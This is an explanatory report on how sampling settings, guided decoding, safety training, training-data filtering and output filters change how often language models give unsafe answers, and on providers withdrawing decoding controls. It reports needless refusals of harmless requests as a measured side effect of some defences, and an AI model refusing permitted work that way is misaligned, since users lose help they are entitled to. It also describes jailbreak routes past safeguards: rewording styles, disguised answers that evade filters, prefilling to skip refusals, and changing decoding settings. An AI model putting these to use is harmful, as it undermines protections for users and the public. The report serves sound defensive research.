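| JailbreakBench | 86.3% | 99.7% | 88.1% | 33.9% |
| XSTest | 91.3% | 98.1% | 88.5% | 56.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 71.9% | 93.4% | 93.0% | 70.9% |

SafeDecoding made the model much safer on WildJailbreak, where plain sampling let through more than a quarter of the harmful prompts. On JailbreakBench it raised safety by 13 points but lowered helpfulness by 54. A mismatched guide may have worsened the loss of helpfulness, because the only official guide available was for the slightly older Llama-3-8B. But Llama-2-7B also needlessly refused more XSTest prompts with SafeDecoding, so the mismatch is unlikely to be the whole cause.

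*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It finds that the probabilities of refusal tokens alone are a poor way to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so a guide that mainly boosts "I'm sorry" will also boost it for many harmless requests. The paper adds other signals from the first token's probabilities, which separate the two more clearly, and reports far fewer successful attacks.

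*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) detects harm during decoding instead of steering the text. At random points in an answer, the software adds "Note that this is" and measures the model's probability for "illegal and unethical" as the next words. The researchers first train the model to make that phrase likely after harmful text and unlikely after harmless text. They say that steering generally causes fewer refusals but often lowers the quality of answers, while detecting and blocking causes more refusals. They report that their detector causes fewer needless refusals than others do.

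Reasoning models show a similar trade-off. Some of the defences tested in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) intervene in the model's written reasoning as it answers, not in its token probabilities. These either reduced compliance with harmful requests but also increased needless refusals, or had little effect.

### Does this count as decoding?

These methods seem to show that decoding can keep generated text harmless. SafeDecoding stopped nearly every attack in its original tests, although it leaves the main model's weights unchanged and alters only how the model picks two tokens.

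The usual reply is that the knowledge of harm comes from a trained component, so guided decoding is training or filtering applied at a different point. The formulas support this. Yang and Klein's rule produces rhymes when the classifier is trained on rhyme. A negative α in DExperts would make text more toxic, and Liu and colleagues warn that others could use the technique to generate hate. At α = 0 the guide has no effect, leaving only the ordinary settings. The distinction between harmless and harmful text comes entirely from the labelled comments or, in SafeDecoding, from the refusals to 36 requests.

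The reply is fair for a developer wondering whether to lower the temperature, because no value of temperature or top-p gives these results. To get them, somebody has to decide what counts as harm, collect examples, train a guide and test it on the model in question.

A developer who can't retrain a model can still make it safer with guided decoding, whatever the method is called. The developer can adjust the strength of the guidance for each request or turn it off, and guidance can redirect a sentence that a filter could only block.

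Guidance and training are also mathematically similar. One common kind of reinforcement learning rewards high-scoring answers and penalizes departures from the original model. Ideally, it produces a model that gives each text x a probability proportional to P(x) × exp(score/β), where P(x) is the original model's probability and β sets the size of the penalty. Controlled decoding aims for the same distribution. Training stores the adjustment in the weights, while guided decoding recalculates it at every step.

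Some recent methods don't need a separate guide. *TrajGuard* (2026) notes that methods like SafeDecoding typically train an expert or a scoring model on safety data. TrajGuard instead checks the main model's hidden states, the numbers computed inside the network, for signs of risk as the model writes. Those states still result from training, but the developer doesn't have to train a new model.

### Fluency, speed and access

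Stronger guidance pulls the text further from what the main model would have written, which can make it less fluent. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, GeDi raised perplexity from 25 to 60. But in the GeDi paper's own test, human raters found no loss of quality. The studies used different prompts and decoding settings, and high perplexity can also result from unusual words rather than bad writing.

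The extra computation varies widely between methods. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for GPT-2 alone and 3.1 for PPLM. DExperts runs three models at every step, and generating ten answers and keeping one takes about ten times the computation of generating one.

A guide's mistakes are also harder to notice than a filter's. If a classifier has learned to treat words from a dialect or the name of a minority as toxic, it makes those words less likely to appear. The user sees text with fewer of them, but no refusal or error message.

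A guide usually has to use the same tokens as the main model, and it may not work with a different main model. Howard and colleagues could test SafeDecoding on only one of their seven models because no official guides existed for the rest. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) lists poor transfer between models, added computation and less useful answers as common weaknesses of decoding-time methods.

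Most of these methods also need the main model's token probabilities at every step. Liu and colleagues used only the 100 most probable tokens, which was all OpenAI's interface gave them for GPT-3. A developer who gets only finished text from a closed service can't reweight tokens, but can generate several answers and have a judge choose among them.

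## What safety training and filters add

Safety training and filters can both cut unsafe output far more than changing the temperature does, but neither stops all of it. Later training weakens refusals, filters block some harmless requests, and the harmful requests that get past safety training may also be the ones most likely to get past a filter.

### Training and temperature on one scale

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of training and temperature with the same prompts and judge. The study used OLMo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released copies from each stage of training. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests in 44 categories, and from the larger AILuminate set. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, labelled each answer as safe or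 unsafe.

| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Temperature | Unsafe rate, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe rate, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Same model, second run | 0 | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| Same model | 0.3 | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| Same model | 0.7 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| Same model | 1.0 | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Same model | 1.3 | 8.3% | 14.1% |
| Same model | 1.6 | 5.7% | 11.2% |

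Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, cut the SORRY-Bench rate from 39.0 to 3.0 percent. After two more stages of training, the final model had a rate of 3.9 percent. Raising the fine-tuned model's temperature from 0 to 1 made no visible difference. The rates stayed between 3.0 and 3.9 percent, a gap of about four answers out of 436, and two greedy runs of the same model differed by just as much. At T = 1, replacing the usual top-p of 0.9 with top-k = 50 gave 4.1 percent, and replacing it with min-p = 0.1 gave 3.0 percent.

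Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 1.3 more than doubled the share of answers that Haiku rated unsafe. The judge supplied with SORRY-Bench rated fewer requests as fulfilled (5.7 percent, down from 15.6), perhaps because the text was already less useful. At T = 1.6 the output broke down, and the SORRY-Bench judge rated no requests as fulfilled.

The sweep covered one small model with one answer per prompt, so it can't show what happens when a user keeps regenerating. Latif and colleagues also tested the base model only with greedy decoding, so a developer could not have reduced its 39.0 percent rate by lowering the temperature. A higher temperature might have raised or lowered the rate.

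The measured effect of training depends on the judge. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, the rate fell fourfold, from 55.4 percent for the base model to 14.2 percent for the fine-tuned one. With Haiku as the judge, it fell thirteenfold. The base model also received its prompts as plain text to continue, without the chat format used for later versions, which may have affected its answers.

### How training moves probability

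Supervised fine-tuning shows the model requests together with good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. It minimizes −Σ log p, as the original training does, but over the tokens of the example answers. If training could adjust the logits directly, one step would change them by

change in zᵢ = η × (yᵢ − pᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token, and η is the size of the step.

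Suppose a model starts its reply to the request for a frightening letter with "Dear" at a probability of 0.70, "I" at 0.20 and one other token at 0.10. The example answer is a refusal that starts with "I". With η = 1, the logit of "I" rises by 0.80, that of "Dear" falls by 0.70 and that of the other token falls by 0.10. The probability of "I" becomes 0.50 and that of "Dear" 0.39. Because "I" now ranks first, lowering the temperature makes the refusal more likely instead of less.

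Real training takes many smaller steps. It also changes the weights rather than changing the logits directly, so the probabilities also shift for requests similar to those in the examples.

Preference training compares whole answers. In direct preference optimization, a common form of it, each example is a pair of answers to the same request, with a label for the better one. If A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one,

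m = β × [log(P_new(A)/P_old(A)) − log(P_new(B)/P_old(B))]

loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

P_old is the model before this stage, P_new is the model in training, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change. The loss falls when A becomes more probable than it was under P_old, or B less probable. Because P covers the complete text, training can make a threat less probable even if it contains only ordinary words, which truncation would let through.

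This formula has no term for safety, so its effect on safety depends on the preference data. Preference training raised OLMo 3's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench from 3.0 to 5.3 percent. Pairs that favour fuller answers could have caused the increase, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Reinforcement learning then lowered the rate to 3.9 percent. On AILuminate, the rate rose at both stages, from 4.8 to 8.9 and then to 9.8 percent.

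The reward matters even more when developers apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Of the five experimental versions of OLMo 3 trained this way, the one trained to follow instructions had an unsafe rate of 10.3 percent on SORRY-Bench, and the one trained on general tasks had a rate of 55.7 percent. The base model's rate was 39.0 percent.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

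Fine-tuning makes a harmful answer less probable but may leave the model with the knowledge to write it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent the model from acquiring that knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents about biology that could help someone develop a weapon. Their filter worked in stages:

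1. Search every document for technical terms on a list.
2. Keep any document with fewer than two of those terms. More than 90 percent of documents passed at this point.
3. Have a small classifier read the rest and remove those it scores above a threshold.

The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught, about 8 percent of the total. Even this version caused no measurable loss of general ability. A word list does less damage when filtering training data than in decoding, because a mistake removes one training document out of many millions instead of spoiling a user's answer.

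O'Brien and colleagues measured the missing knowledge with harmless questions on related biology. When the models couldn't compare the answer options, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas earlier safeguards for open models usually fail within a few hundred steps. Sampling settings can't restore this knowledge either, because a model that never learned a fact has no basis for ranking the right answer above the wrong ones.

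The filtered models still answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A model that can search the web may therefore regain much of what filtering removed.

Filtering training data also seems to work badly against toxicity and compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other projects in which models trained on less toxic data were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. They suggest that precise technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can develop without any particular document. Toxic text such as a threat to a neighbour needs no specialist knowledge, so this would also help explain why the model that Welbl and colleagues trained on much cleaner web text still wrote toxic continuations of harmless prompts about as often as GPT-2.

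The experiment is limited because it used small models without chat training and tested their knowledge, not their ability to carry out a plan.

### What later training undoes

Many developers give a safety-trained model further training for their own purposes. This can weaken its refusals even when the new examples are harmless, as Fraser and colleagues found in an experiment. They cite another experiment in which training on deliberately harmful examples cut a model's refusals of unsafe instructions from 100 percent to about 1 percent.

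To find out why retraining on harmless examples can make a model less safe, researchers kept the training questions the same but replaced the human answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. Retraining on these answers reduced safety much less, and with one of the two sets of questions it made the model slightly safer at first. Most of the loss in safety therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar answers rather than from retraining itself.

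The update rule for fine-tuning suggests why. When the training answers are sampled from the model itself, each token appears about as often as the model predicts, so yᵢ − pᵢ averages about zero and the weights hardly change. Human answers contain tokens to which the model gave low probability, so they change the weights more, and nothing in the update rule preserves the refusals.

Training a model to reason better can also make it less safe. VibeThinker-3B is a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B. Latif and colleagues tested both models on 200 harmful prompts, with eight answers per prompt. They found that 16.6 percent of VibeThinker-3B's final answers were unsafe, compared with 12.3 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's.

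They then reduced the rate to 10.4 percent with only 30 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Their method makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy's answers, and moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. A separate term pulls the weights back towards their starting values so that the model keeps its other abilities. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell only from 93.0 to 92.5 percent.

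This repair worked in a single training run. Claude Opus 4.8 both supplied the training scores and judged the final test, so some of the improvement may be specific to its way of scoring.

Safety training is also less effective against some rewordings. Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 different styles and scored the responses with the benchmark's own judge. Under the most effective style for each model, the share of requests fulfilled rose from 13.1 to 91.5 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 23.2 to 58.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 17.0 to 26.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These are worst cases, but an attacker can try many styles and keep the one that works.

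### Switching reasoning on

Some models can answer with or without written reasoning, using the same weights. Latif and colleagues used this option in four sizes of Qwen3 to test whether reasoning alone changes the unsafe rate. They again took prompts from both collections and used greedy decoding for every answer.

| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on | Unsafe content in the reasoning |
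|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.1% | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% | 33.4% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% | 17.2% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning raised the rate at every size, though the increase for the largest model could be due to chance. With SORRY-Bench's judge, the increase for that model was much larger, from 37.1 to 58.6 percent of requests fulfilled. Reasoning may focus a model on completing the task, but the experiment doesn't show that this caused the increase.

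The effect varies greatly between models. Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect in a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. If users can see the reasoning, a safety test has to cover it too, since the model may write a page of harmful detail before it refuses.

### Refusing harmless requests

Training on refusals can make a model refuse harmless requests. An example that makes a refusal's opening "I" more likely after a request for a threatening letter may also make it more likely after a request for a firm but polite one. The direct safety training that Wang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B had this side effect.

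Developers counter this by including harmless requests in the training and rewarding useful answers to them. The repair of VibeThinker-3B did so with half of its prompts. For a harmless request, the reward was

reward = (helpfulness grade − 1)/4

where the grade runs from 1 for a refusal to 5 for a fully helpful answer. A model that refused everything would thus earn nothing on half the prompts. Even so, the researchers didn't have a suitable test of needless refusals, so the repaired model may still refuse too often.

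### Where a filter reads

A filter can read text at three points.

A request filter checks the prompt before the model answers. This saves the computation of answering blocked prompts, but the filter has to predict what the answer would contain. For example, "Write a letter to my neighbour about the dog" looks harmless, but the model might still produce a threat.

An output filter checks the answer itself, so it can catch that threat. If it waits for the complete text, the user has to wait too. Chat services usually display each word as the model produces it, and a filter can't stop the user from seeing a word that is already on the screen.

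A streaming filter scores the unfinished answer after every token or every few tokens, and the software stops the answer when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes such a filter, in use since the Claude 4 models. The stream ends with the stop reason "refusal", and the developer has to decide what the program shows instead.

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text, so developers set it by weighing missed harm against false alarms. Changing the threshold is almost as quick as changing the temperature, but it applies to an estimate of harm instead of to token probabilities.

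A filter's false alarm does less harm if another model can answer the request. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists filters for cybersecurity and biology, and says developers can have declined requests sent automatically to a different model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, another Claude model can usually answer them.

Filters also complicate comparisons between models. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, the provider blocked 96 of the 1,200 AILuminate prompts sent to GPT-5.5, and another 115 got empty responses. The researchers counted all 211 as safe. Leaving them out raises the model's unsafe rate from 2.5 to 3.0 percent. A low unsafe rate for a commercial service therefore reflects the whole service, and we can't tell from it how much the model's training contributed.

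### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most thoroughly tested filter systems, which protects Anthropic's models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should block and allow. A language model generated example requests and answers for each item, and other software translated and reworded them to add variety. The researchers then trained two language models on these examples, one to check requests and one to check answers as the protected model produces them.

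Like the classifier in FUDGE, the answer filter learns to judge a complete text from only its beginning. During training, the score gradually changes from the estimate at the current token to the highest estimate so far. This matches how the filter is used, because a single high score stops an answer for good.

To test the first version of the filter, paid testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to nearly all of a set of ten forbidden questions. None of the methods they reported worked on all ten. But the filter would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a public service.

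For a later version, the researchers expanded the list of allowed subjects, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller, cheaper model as the filter. They tested it on automatically generated jailbreak attempts, this time about chemical weapons only:

| | Without the filters | With the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts blocked | 14% | 95% |
| Extra refusals in ordinary traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points |
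| Extra computation | – | 23.7% |

The 0.38 percentage points amount to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample. People who asked about chemistry got more of these refusals than others did. Covering more subjects also led to more refusals, with the improved filters refusing about 1.74 percent of traffic under the original, wider constitution.

Sharma and colleagues also asked a general-purpose model, with no special training, whether each text was harmful. This is the easiest filter to build, but in their comparison it blocked fewer attacks, refused more ordinary conversations and used more computation than the trained filters.

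Filters must be accurate, and the rest of the software must reliably act on their flags. One tester's apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports one real universal jailbreak, found through a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find flaws.

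### A filter that reads request and answer together

When separate filters check the request and the answer, an attacker can get past them by disguising the answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore had one filter read both together. Disguises can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one disguise and 49 percent with another.

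Reading everything with a capable filter is expensive, so the researchers added a cheap first check. It uses a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model has already computed inside its network:

probability of harm = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of internal numbers, w and b are weights learned from examples, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The software averages the result over neighbouring tokens before applying σ, so one alarming word doesn't stop an answer about killing cancer cells. If the probe's score is high, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

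Cunningham and colleagues also changed how the probe learns from unfinished text. "Dear neighbour" can open a friendly letter or a threatening one. If training labels both openings with the fate of the whole letter, the best estimate after those two words is about 0.5, although the words themselves are harmless. The researchers give more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm:

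weight at token t = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the probe's averaged score before σ, and τ sets how concentrated the weights are. This is the softmax formula with a temperature, used here in training a filter. The harmless opening now counts for little, so the probe can call it harmless without a penalty.

The table compares four versions. A serious flaw is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

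| System | Computation, relative to the older design | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious flaws found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small filter, then a large one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Screening exchanges with a probe first saves a lot of computation. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed only about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage. The system would have refused 0.05 percent of exchanges, and some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the share of exchanges wrongly refused is even lower.

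The gain in safety is less certain because the counts of serious flaws are small. At the rate found for the system with a small filter and then a large one, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 serious flaws on average, so finding one is not good evidence of progress. The versions also protected different Claude models. For the system with two filters in sequence, expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

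Even a filter with a very low false alarm rate can produce more wrong refusals than correct ones, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service gets a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the model gives unsafe answers to 40 of those. A filter that catches 90 percent of the unsafe answers stops 36. If it also blocks 0.38 percent of the harmless requests, it wrongly refuses about 3,800. At 0.05 percent, it wrongly refuses about 500.

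### How much an open filter misses

Developers who run their own models can add a free filter, such as Meta's Llama Guard series. Latif and colleagues had Llama Guard 2, an older member of the series, label the same AILuminate answers as Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged far fewer:

| Model that wrote the answers | Flagged by Haiku | Flagged by Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
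| OLMo 3, fine-tuned, T = 1 | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.5% | 4.9% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 54.5% | 26.9% |

Even if Haiku also labeled every flagged answer unsafe, these figures mean that Llama Guard 2 caught at most about a third of the Qwen2.5-3B answers that Haiku labeled unsafe, and half of the VibeThinker-1.5B ones. Some of Haiku's labels may be wrong, and its rules about what counts as harmful differ from Llama Guard 2's. Newer filters may do better, but the gap shows why a developer should test a filter on the answers of the model it will protect.

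Llama Guard 2 may also wrongly flag broken text as harmful. As the temperature of the fine-tuned OLMo 3 rose from 1.3 to 1.6, the share of answers that Llama Guard 2 flagged grew from 4.2 to 7.5 percent, while the share that Haiku flagged fell from 14.1 to 11.2 percent.

### Combining layers

Suppose safety training leaves a model with an unsafe rate of 4 percent on harmful requests, and a filter catches 90 percent of unsafe answers. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the model gives 400 unsafe answers, and the filter lets 40 of them through, which is 0.4 percent. In general,

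remaining unsafe rate = P(unsafe answer) × P(filter misses it, given that the model produced it)

The result of 0.4 percent assumes that the filter does as well on the answers the model actually produces as on those in its own test. The assumption fails if the same requests tend to fool both. In this invented example, a tenth of the requests are disguised. The developer measured the filter's catch rate by giving it one unsafe answer for every request:

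| | Plain requests | Disguised requests | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Unsafe answers from the model | 90 (1%) | 310 (31%) | 400 (4%) |
| Filter's catch rate in the developer's test | 95% | 45% | 90% |
| Unsafe answers that reach the user | 4.5 | 170.5 | 175 (1.75%) |

The model's unsafe rate is still 4 percent and the filter still catches 90 percent in its test, but more than four times as many unsafe answers get through as the simple calculation predicts. This is because training has already dealt with the plain requests, so the filter is left mostly with the kind it handles worst.

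Safety layers work best when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attacks, their probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate filter's scores than the scores of two separate filters agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a filter also let fewer attacks through than combining two filters, even though the probe adds almost no compute.

Sharma and colleagues tested models on a sample of the prompts written by their paid testers. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of these prompts, and a safety-trained one to 14 percent. Adding a request filter to the trained model cut this to 2 percent, and then adding an answer filter cut it to 0.5 percent. The effect of training looks small here partly because the testers had softened their questions to get past the filters, which also gave the model less reason to refuse.

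Temperature changes the first factor in this calculation. With the OLMo 3 figures and a filter that independently catches 90 percent, raising T from 1 to 1.3 would increase the remaining rate from 0.34 to 0.83 percent. Lowering T from 1 to 0 would make no measurable difference.

Even if only 0.4 percent of harmful requests get an unsafe answer, 1,000 independent requests have a 98 percent chance of producing at least one. But someone who needs help with many steps in a row is less likely to succeed as the number of steps grows. In a simple model from Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent. Real steps aren't independent, since a method that works once may work again, so the researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

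Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without a filter, so its safeguards have to be in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtered training data with circuit breaking, a form of safety training that disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Data filtering could not stop the model from using dangerous information in the prompt, but circuit breaking did. Circuit breaking alone quickly failed under further training on harmless text, which data filtering withstood. The combination resisted more kinds of attack than either method alone, but it failed when the researchers both retrained the model and put the information missing from its training data in the prompt.

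## What deployed systems show

Researchers ran most of the temperature and truncation experiments on models whose settings they could change freely. Developers often can no longer change these settings on the strongest commercial models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withdrew temperature and top-p from most of their new models during 2025 and 2026. Lowering the temperature is now mainly an option for older models and for models that developers run themselves. Companies have also published accounts of failures in deployed systems, and a developer's choice of temperature did not cause any of the three best documented ones.

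### Settings the large providers have withdrawn

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, a developer who tried to set the temperature to 0.2 got an error message. According to the forum post *GPT-5 models*, the model accepted only the default value of 1.

Under OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6*, developers can set temperature and top-p only when the reasoning effort option is "none", which means the model doesn't reason before it answers. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none". GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable of the family, do not, so developers can't set a temperature for these two models at all. OpenAI's general reference page still lists temperatures from 0 to 2, with only a note that support can differ between models, so a developer who doesn't read the guide for a particular model could easily miss the restriction.

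Google has been phasing out decoding settings more gradually. Its *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* described temperature, top-p and top-k as "no longer recommended". From Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards, the interface ignores all three, and *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite* warns that later generations will return an error if they are set. Gemini 4 Argon still ignores them, according to *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon*. Setting the frequency or presence penalty already causes an error on Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to the *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*.

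According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic stopped developers from setting both temperature and top-p with Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. It applied the same rule to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, dropped support for custom values of temperature, top-p and top-k.

On 21 October 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its API. It rejects any request that contains one of the three sampling fields, even if the field is set to its default value, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields* (2026). Developers who want custom sampling on an older model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, can keep using the 2023 version of the API.

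| Company | Models | Temperature and top-p |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Supported only with reasoning effort "none" |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash and later models, including 4 Argon | Ignored |
| Anthropic, as reported by EconoTimes | Claude Opus 4.7 and later models | Default values only, and no fields at all on the 2026 interface |
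| Anthropic, as reported by EconoTimes | Older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Custom values only on the 2023 interface |

### The reasons the companies give

Google says it made the change because Gemini 3's reasoning is "optimized for the default settings". This reason concerns quality and is consistent with its earlier warning that low temperatures can cause looping. OpenAI lists temperature and top-p as unsupported fields without explaining why, and Anthropic's release notes give no reason either.

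None of the three companies presents the withdrawal as a safety measure. It removes high temperatures, at which models lost some refusals in the refusal tests, but also low temperatures, which often make refusals steadier. The change could therefore improve or reduce safety for a given developer, and its effect is not evidence of the companies' motive.

Withdrawing the settings also affects watermarks, hidden patterns that let software recognize machine-written text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark if the developer changes temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason for withdrawing the settings.

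### What developers can still control

Claude runs requests that leave out the three fields at a temperature of 1.0, EconoTimes reports. In an earlier example, halving the temperature cut compliance with a harmful request from 5 percent to 0.3 percent. A developer who can't set the temperature has to lower the 5 percent rate some other way, and also can't use greedy decoding to make answers more repeatable.

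To make output more predictable, Google advises developers to write a system instruction with explicit rules. Unlike temperature, an instruction becomes part of the prompt, so it changes the logits and can make a different token the most likely. "Begin with an apology" might raise the probability of "sorry" after "I am" from 0.50 to 0.95 and lower the probability that the reply contains a threat. The model still draws its tokens at random, and it may not follow the instruction. Google's guide for Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended such rules "to ensure determinism". The guide for Gemini 3.6 Flash more accurately replaces "ensure" with "improve".

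For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google also suggests an output schema, which, like a grammar, fixes the form of an answer but not its meaning. Its other suggestion is to change the thinking level, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. Google calls this the main control over quality, speed and token use, and advises developers to test their tasks at all three levels and choose the lowest one that is good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic offer similar controls called "effort". Anthropic says developers can lower the effort on Claude Opus 5.5 but can't switch reasoning off.

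More reasoning doesn't necessarily make answers safer. In the small Qwen3 models that Latif and colleagues tested, switching reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe answers. Developers can't predict from this result what happens in Gemini 4 or GPT-6, which are much more capable and were trained differently. But it is still a good reason to test harmful requests as well as ordinary tasks when comparing thinking levels.

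Guided decoding, which needs token probabilities, has become harder to use with these services. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities whenever the model reasons. A method such as DExperts would have no probabilities to reweight on GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI's interface does return probabilities, it gives them for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, according to its reference page.

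Developers can still generate several finished answers and have a judge choose among them. OpenAI's API allows up to 128 answers per request, according to its reference page, though some models may not support this. The API also has a moderation option that can either score the input and output or block them. Gemini 3.8 Flash returns an error if a developer requests several answers at once, so the developer has to send the request once for each answer.

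### Writing the start of the answer

Google and Anthropic have also withdrawn prefilling, a control that affects safety more directly. It let developers write the first words of the model's answer and have the model continue from there. Prefilling has ordinary uses, such as Google's example of starting an answer with "Translation:" so that the model goes straight to the translation. Gemini 3.6 Flash now returns an error for prefilled requests, and Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 dropped support for them in February 2026.

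An attacker can use prefilling to skip the point where a model would refuse, as Wang, Zhu and Cheng did with Llama-2-7B. Neither company gives this as the reason for its change, but the attack no longer works directly through these interfaces. It still works on any model the attacker runs on their own computer.

### Settings that change nothing

A setting that the interface ignores can mislead a developer more than one that causes an error. If a developer sends Gemini 3.6 Flash a temperature of 0, the request succeeds and the answer looks normal, but the setting has no effect. The developer may believe for months that the chatbot uses greedy decoding.

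The same request can also succeed or fail depending on how it reaches the model. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, while Anthropic's own interface can reject them. A program that seems to work through OpenRouter may therefore fail when connected directly to Anthropic.

An ignored temperature setting could also spoil an experiment. If a researcher sends Gemini 3.6 Flash 1,000 harmful requests with T set to 0 and again with T set to 1, both runs use the same temperature, so finding the same refusal rate would not show that temperature makes no difference to refusal in this model. Before comparing settings, the researcher should check that they take effect, for example by asking for a random word 50 times at each temperature and comparing the variety.

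### Models that people run themselves

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Whoever runs it chooses the temperature, truncation and penalties, and can leave out any filter. Software such as vLLM accepts a high temperature for a bedtime story or greedy decoding for a medical chatbot, whether or not the model's maker recommends it.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, doesn't let developers change the temperature or top-p for Kimi K2.6 on its hosted service, but people who download the weights can set both. The table gives the hosted service's defaults for three groups of Kimi models and Qwen's recommendation for its Qwen3 models.

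| Model | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, when reasoning | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Kimi K2 series | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2-thinking series | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Fixed by the service | 0.95, fixed |

These values are sensible starting points for coherent text, but a developer can't use them to predict how often output will be unsafe, which depends on the model and the requests it gets. The values also vary between models from the same maker, so a developer who copied 0.6 from a Kimi K2 model to a Kimi K2-thinking model would not be using the second model's default.

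People who want harmful answers can also change the decoding settings. Qi and colleagues found that doing so was often enough to get past the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat. A commercial service can prevent this kind of attack by fixing the settings. The maker of an open-weight model can only recommend settings, and an attacker has no reason to follow them.

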